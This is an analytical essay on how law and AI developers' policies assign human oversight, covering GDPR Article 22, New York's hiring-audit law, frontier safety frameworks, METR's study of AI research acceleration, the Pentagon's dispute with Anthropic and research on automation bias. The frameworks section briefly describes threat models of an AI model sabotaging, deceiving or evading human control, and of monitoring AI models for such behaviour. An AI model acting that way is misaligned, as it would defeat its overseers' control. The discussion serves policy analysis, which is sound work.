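Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It doesn't cover software that chooses which film to recommend, because the effect is trivial even though the software acts alone. It also doesn't cover a caseworker who studies a file and cancels someone's benefits, because the decision isn't automated. It would cover software that cancelled the benefits by itself.

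When the article applies, it forbids the decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision has been made and the person has complained.

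The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person between the computer and the decision. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they finalised in 2018, which said that the person must have real influence on the result and the authority and competence to change it. A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee routinely applies whatever the computer produces. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a rejected applicant can't see whether the employee thought about the file.

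### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them, but SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

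If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, applicants would have had a gap in their legal protection. The bank made the decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but Article 22 and the related right to an explanation wouldn't have applied to it because, by its own account, it hadn't decided anything.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't object.

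SCHUFA makes it harder to avoid the article by having a person nominally make the decision, because a court can consider how much the score affected the outcome as well as who formally decided. But the judgment doesn't specify how strong the score's influence has to be. A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 probably draws strongly on it, though it could still say that its staff considered each case and nearly always agreed with the score. A bank that follows the score in 80 cases out of 100 could argue that its staff make the decisions.

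### Proposed and actual changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The main substantive change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would make it easier to automate decisions such as whether to grant an ordinary loan. The proposal is in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and two product safety laws but did not change the GDPR.

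Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. The new rules allow most significant automated decisions, provided people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

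### New York's hiring law and the nominal human

Critics of basing oversight requirements on machine autonomy argue that this encourages companies to play down the machine's part in a decision. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, offers some evidence. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

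The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on a score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Like Article 22, the law depends on how much of the decision is left to people, but it isn't a pure autonomy trigger, since a tool can count even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

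An employer can sometimes avoid the law by making a small change to its procedure. If it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and work experience 30% each, the law covers the tool. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, the law no longer covers the tool, even though the same software still scores the same applicants and most of them will get the same result.

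For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, of which 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

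These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email or put the audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from a case where the law doesn't apply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers couldn't check whether this was true, or whether any of these employers had changed their procedures to avoid being covered by the law.

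Fear of lawsuits may also help explain the low count. The law sets no limit on bias, but publishing a bad result could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, and changing the trigger wouldn't remove that incentive to hide it. In a related study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The published results also look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 measurements below 0.8, the ratio between groups' success rates that American regulators often treat as a warning sign.

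Still, the study identifies a real weakness. An applicant could meet the same software at two companies but be protected by an audit at only one of them, because of how each company describes its own decisions. *Null Compliance* recommends tying the law to the purpose of the tool, so that it covers any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking. The AI Act already does something close to this. The study acknowledges that the current law may encourage employers to rely less on software, and that a purpose-based law would remove that incentive. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

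### Lists that go out of date

One weakness of regulating by purpose is that lawmakers have to anticipate the dangerous uses. Annex III is an exhaustive list, so a dangerous use that isn't on it isn't high-risk under that annex. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. For example, the annex has no entry for software that ranks prospective tenants for a private landlord, although such software would be high-risk if it scored their creditworthiness.

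The new bans show how slowly a list can change. Apps that undress people in photographs were already common when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its list of banned practices did not include them. The explicit ban required an amendment and took effect two and a half years later. An autonomy trigger wouldn't have helped, because a person asks for each image. A general rule about serious harm to others could have covered the apps from the start.

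General-purpose systems are also hard to classify, because the same chatbot can plan a holiday or rank job applicants. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, which a provider could try to leave vague. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, explains that if a company markets a system for a broad range of uses, the Commission would count high-risk uses as intended unless the company consistently excludes them. An employer that ignores such an exclusion and uses the chatbot to rank applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

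This closes much of the gap in law, but the manager of a small firm who pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot is unlikely to know that the firm has become the provider of a high-risk AI system, and regulators are unlikely to find out. AI agents make the problem harder, because they can move from an unlisted use to a listed one in the middle of a task.

The objection is stronger against lists than against third-party tests in general. Article 22 has no list of uses, and its phrase "similarly significantly affects" could cover a refused tenancy or a kind of decision that nobody has automated yet. But a company may not know whether a decision is significant enough until a court rules on it. Annex III gives companies more certainty, but it can leave people without protection until lawmakers notice a new use.

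### One CV-ranking tool under both laws

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job. A tool compares each CV with the job description, gives it a score out of 100 and ranks the applicants. The company interviews 20 people and rejects the rest. The company could involve a recruiter in several ways. In the table, the AI Act's high-risk duties are assumed to apply already.

| Arrangement | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 |
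|---|---|---|
| The tool invites 20 people and rejects 980 by itself | High-risk | Applies |
| A recruiter approves the whole ranking in ten minutes | High-risk | Probably applies |
| A recruiter reads the top 100 CVs and chooses 20 | High-risk | Probably applies to the other 900 |
| A recruiter reads every CV and often departs from the ranking | High-risk | Probably doesn't apply |

The AI Act gives the same result in every row. Evaluating job applicants is one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical example. In that example, recruiters can override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its scores are a main input to their decisions. The vendor couldn't claim that ranking is only preparation. Even if it could, no exemption would be available, because the tool predicts how well people would do a job, which is profiling.

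Under the GDPR, the recruiter makes a difference. Losing the chance of a job is a significant effect, and the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the decisions Article 22 covers. With no recruiter, the article clearly applies. In the second arrangement, the recruiter spends an average of 0.6 seconds on each applicant, which can hardly count as a real influence on the result. SCHUFA supports the same conclusion, though it involved a credit bureau that scored people on its own account. A hiring vendor often processes data on the employer's behalf, and in that case a court might treat the employer as the one making an automated decision.

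In the third arrangement, the recruiter reviews only the 100 applicants the tool scored highest. Reading their CVs takes five hours, at three minutes each, which looks like serious human oversight. But the other 900 applicants are rejected because of their scores, and no one reads their applications. Reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours and defeat much of the purpose of buying the tool.

If Article 22 applies, the company needs one of its exceptions. It might argue that automation is necessary for making a contract with the successful applicant. The data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have no practical alternative to an automatic first sift. The argument is weaker with 1,000 applications, which one recruiter could read in a little over a week. Under the Commission's proposed change, the company could no longer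 lose the exception merely because a person could have done the work. If the exception applied, rejected applicants could ask for a person to reconsider their applications.

The AI Act gives applicants different protection. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people can obtain an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system, and for most of the Act's duties, companies that commit a breach can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Like Article 22, the right to an explanation covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, but the decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right still applies when a recruiter signs off on it. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't entitle the applicant to have a person review the application.

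The recruiter's role would also affect what Article 14 requires. If the tool rejects people by itself, suitable measures might include reading a random sample of 50 rejected CVs and suspending the tool if the sample includes good candidates. If a recruiter signs off on the ranking, the measures would have to give them enough time and information to disagree. Sampling the rejected CVs would be useful there too, because a recruiter who sees only the top of the ranking can't tell whom the tool has missed.

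## Danger to the public as the test: AI developers' policies

The EU AI Act bases most of its duties on what people use a system for. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models also publish their own safety frameworks, which depend on what a model could do, either if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model can cross a threshold before anyone has misused it, even if a person still approves everything it does.

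### The thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks three areas of ability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has a longer list.

| Developer | Mass harm to outsiders | The model's autonomy, or faster AI research |
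|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | Sabotage by a trusted AI system; automated research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves AI |
| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation | Faster or automated AI research; evading human control |

The thresholds for mass harm come close to testing only for danger to third parties. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold applies to a system that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one applies to a system that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Of the terms in the formula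 for expected harm, these thresholds cover the worst-case number of people exposed and the worst-case severity for each of them, but not the likelihood of an attack.

The lists differ in ways that matter to outsiders. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so two models from different developers can face different rules even if they are equally good at hacking. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and deals with it through other policies, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

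Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires more than autonomy. People must rely heavily on the system, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and to deceive. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses this danger under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1", but a highly autonomous model with no access to sensitive assets wouldn't cross the threshold.

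Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomy alone a smaller role. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the levels of ability it first considered didn't justify the stricter safeguards. OpenAI now treats long-range autonomy and self-replication as subjects for research. Autonomy still triggers some reporting, as Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover any unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

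### What the developers must do

None of these thresholds requires a person to approve a model's individual outputs. The developer's duties mostly concern filters, security and testing. For models that could help with known weapons, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with software, vet the trusted users who may bypass it, and protect the model from theft. For models that could help with new weapons, it plans to extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. To address possible sabotage, it promises to report on what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

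The research threshold calls for the most oversight. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its reports.

People make the main decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development and release can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some board members, must also approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway. This is a kind of senior review, but the reviewers run or govern the company that wants to release the product.

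OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release once a model reaches High capability, and also during development once it reaches Critical. Autonomy helps to separate the two levels. For example, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. The gap has become more pressing because OpenAI, after rating earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol only High, has since announced that it can't rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

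Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. For its AI research thresholds, it also expects a safety case before large-scale use inside the company, where a model could do damage even if it is never released.

### Anthropic's research threshold and METR's findings

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, reporting a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

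The acceleration test has two parts. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably speed progress up further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, their combined yearly gain was ninefold, and the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, since researchers are only one input to progress.

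Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In an amended filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

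Between those two statements, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

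*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which implies that progress without AI's help would be running at roughly 1.2 times its old rate. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates of the overall acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The scores come largely from tasks with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

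The public evidence therefore fits a doubling but doesn't establish one. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She estimates that doubling overall progress might require making researchers' own work about ten times faster, since they also need computing power for experiments and each new improvement is harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

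Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This may be justified, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger. But the public then has to rely on the judgment of a few people who have seen the data.

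The timing of Anthropic's announcement is also open to question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic calls a model that crosses the research threshold "highly capable" and must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers one. It has also promised to delay development and release as needed if it has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. But the pace of progress describes a company rather than a single model, and Anthropic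 relied on its expectations of future models. It could therefore argue that none of its current models is "highly capable" and that it doesn't have to obtain the outside review yet. The promise to delay would still apply, because it also covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop.

### When a professional must check the output

Developers' usage policies are closer to ordinary human oversight. They limit how customers may use a model, and in some fields they require a person to check its output.

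The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review advice or decisions before they reach the people affected. This requirement applies to law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing, educational testing and journalism. The stated reason is that these fields are vital to public welfare and social equity, a rationale that covers both users and third parties.

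Who needs protection varies even within a field. In finance, a mistake in investment advice usually harms the person who asked for it, while a mistake in loan approval harms an applicant who may not know that the lender used AI. Medical and legal guidance mainly puts the person seeking it at risk, whereas CV screening and tenancy decisions put the people being assessed at risk.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, separate the two more clearly. One rule forbids tailored advice that needs a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It mainly protects the person receiving the advice. Another rule forbids automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Those areas include employment, credit, housing and migration, where the people the decisions are about bear the risk, and critical infrastructure,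 where a mistake could injure bystanders. Google's generative AI policy has a similar rule against automated decisions made without human supervision that damage people's rights.

The rules on automated decisions combine autonomy with harm to others, much as Article 22 of the GDPR does, and they have the same weakness. A recruiter who approves a ranking of 1,000 applicants in ten minutes has arguably carried out a "human review". Anthropic's requirement that a qualified professional review the output is stricter, but the company has said it applies to output shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The policy lists CV screening among the uses it covers, but it isn't clear whether the requirement applies to a ranking that only the employer sees.

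These duties are also hard to enforce. A developer can see the CVs and the request to rank them, but not whether anyone at the employer read the applications afterwards. If the developer discovers a breach, it can close the employer's account, but the rejected applicants get no explanation or second review unless the law provides for them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic used both tests, danger to the public and machine autonomy, when it set limits on the American military's use of its Claude models. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted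 to use them for all lawful purposes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence. On surveillance, he warned that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the government can already buy many such records without a warrant. He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

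The weapons limit applies only when no human is involved, so it is an autonomy test. But Amodei justified it by the danger to people, and that reason would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. The surveillance limit depends on who is affected. It protects only people in the United States, and it would apply even if an analyst read every file before anyone acted on it. Neither limit covers software that proposes targets for officers to approve, such as the Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude.

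The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to make its own national security decisions. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes months of talks between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department refused to let a supplier write those limits into a contract.

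The Pentagon's position is a serious one, because voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company, and commanders need to know that a tool will work when they use it. But a promise to stay within the law adds little protection where the law is permissive. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's limits mattered most for uses that were already legal or could become legal.

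OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The wording OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, the Pentagon can decide how strict this clause is.

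When Amodei refused to back down, President Trump and Defence Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling still lets the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier, but the government can't punish Anthropic more widely, for example by telling contractors to end unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

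The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In mid-October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier that sets such limits, not whether the limits were wise.

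### Can a voluntary policy protect outsiders?

Customers who dislike a developer's policy can buy from someone else. People who could die in an attack planned with a model's help, or whose movements an agency could track with one, don't have that choice. They usually have no contract with the developer and no way to object when it changes its policy.

Developers change their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following if others don't. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Some of these revisions strengthened oversight, for instance by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an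 outside review, but the people the policy is meant to protect had no vote on any of them.

The developers also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that it had crossed its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May METR (2026) judged that the company's first risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, and argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

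Outside review is a weaker safeguard when reviewers need the company's permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic replies that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the cautious company loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic therefore makes conditional promises, such as matching its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that those competitors can all contain catastrophic risk. It also says it would strongly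 consider pausing in other circumstances.

This is a reasonable defence of not stopping alone, but it is also an admission that one company's policy can't keep the public safe. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Voluntary safeguards can nevertheless protect people who have never heard of them. A filter that blocks help with a pathogen applies to every request that passes through it. A promise about a customer's conduct is weaker, because the customer can switch suppliers. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a model whose supplier accepted all lawful uses, so Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some kinds of surveillance but gave no one a right not to be watched.

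Some of these policies are becoming legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Each developer still sets its own thresholds, so a company that doubts it can keep a commitment can change it beforehand, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

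## Whether human involvement reduces the harm

Three rules rest on the assumption that people catch machines' mistakes: Anthropic's requirement that a professional check certain output, the AI Act's two-person check on face matches, and the Pentagon's exemption for weapons whose targets an operator selects. An autonomy test and a third-party test call for a person in different cases, but if the aim is to prevent harm, both need that assumption to be true.

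The formula for expected harm accounts for the dangerous errors that people catch, but not for the harm they cause when they overrule a machine that was right. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 benefits claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors but also overturns a tenth of the 900 correct decisions. The review removes 50 errors and adds 90, so 140 people end up with the wrong decision instead of 100. Whether review reduces harm therefore depends on both how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they overturn correct ones.

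### Accepting wrong advice

Some of the largest effects of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they did much worse with a wrong suggestion than inexperienced readers did with a right one.

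Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval: 8.3 to 19.7). The scores include three cases with no planted errors, so the difference on the flawed cases was probably larger.

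Pathologists in another experiment were harder to mislead. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw the AI's estimate and could then revise their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments made with AI advice. In 38 of them, about 7%, a pathologist abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice, and in 29 a pathologist corrected a mistake because of good advice. Under time pressure, the pathologists didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. Having to make their own estimate first may have protected them, since the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan didn't have to do this. None of these experiments tested that explanation, however.

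Human review also prevents less harm when errors are hard to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, and people who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A benefits clerk may likewise notice a misspelt name but miss a score that gives too much weight to a gap in someone's employment.

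Much of this research uses artificial tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The bias was weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

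One trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors simply adopted an AI's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help and found the two sets barely distinguishable. This result is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show how many serious errors the doctors would have caught.

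### Rejecting good advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets deferred to machines less than civilians did, although soldiers might be expected to defer more because they work under time pressure and follow procedures. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds per picture, gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could then change the answer.

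In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was correct. The estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. The experiment can't show how the cadets would behave in combat, or whether they would notice a threat that the machine had missed.

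The AI Act requires human oversight partly to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's research centre tested whether reviewers do prevent it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of real applicants for a small job or loan. Some had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

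The professionals followed both AIs to the same limited extent. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the gender balance of their choices. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, and with the generic AI it reversed, putting women at a disadvantage. The participants also overruled the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The fair AI's designers had done more to reduce gender bias than the people reviewing the generic AI did. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

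Rejecting good advice can also harm people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. A hospital that warns its staff to distrust AI may therefore protect some patients from its errors but harm others by leading staff to reject correct advice.

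### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some left the final decision to an official's discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. This usually meant that the official had to understand the algorithm, be free to overrule it and not rely on it too much.

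Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. London police officers using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but mostly to detain people the software had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm works don't reliably help either, and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

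His second objection is that the reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to buy the software if a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. To improve sentencing, the software has to change some sentences, and then the judge's discretion doesn't guarantee protection against its errors.

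Green thinks an agency that expects its staff to constantly overrule an algorithm should fix the algorithm or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that any human review works, and to get public approval before using it. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment of decision, so his criticism doesn't cover audits or public review, which he wants more of.

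Green is right that an untested reviewer shouldn't count as a safeguard, but his evidence doesn't show that review always fails. He mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Poor results in one court or police force are a reason to check how reviewers perform elsewhere, as his proposal would require.

### What a test of oversight would measure

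*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company's oversight arrangements satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company can tick every box and still have overseers who miss most errors. The other way is to run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and overrule the machine correctly.

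If reviewers first record their own answer, the researchers can also see what the machine's advice did to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the cases in which person and machine disagree:

| Reviewer's first answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Result |
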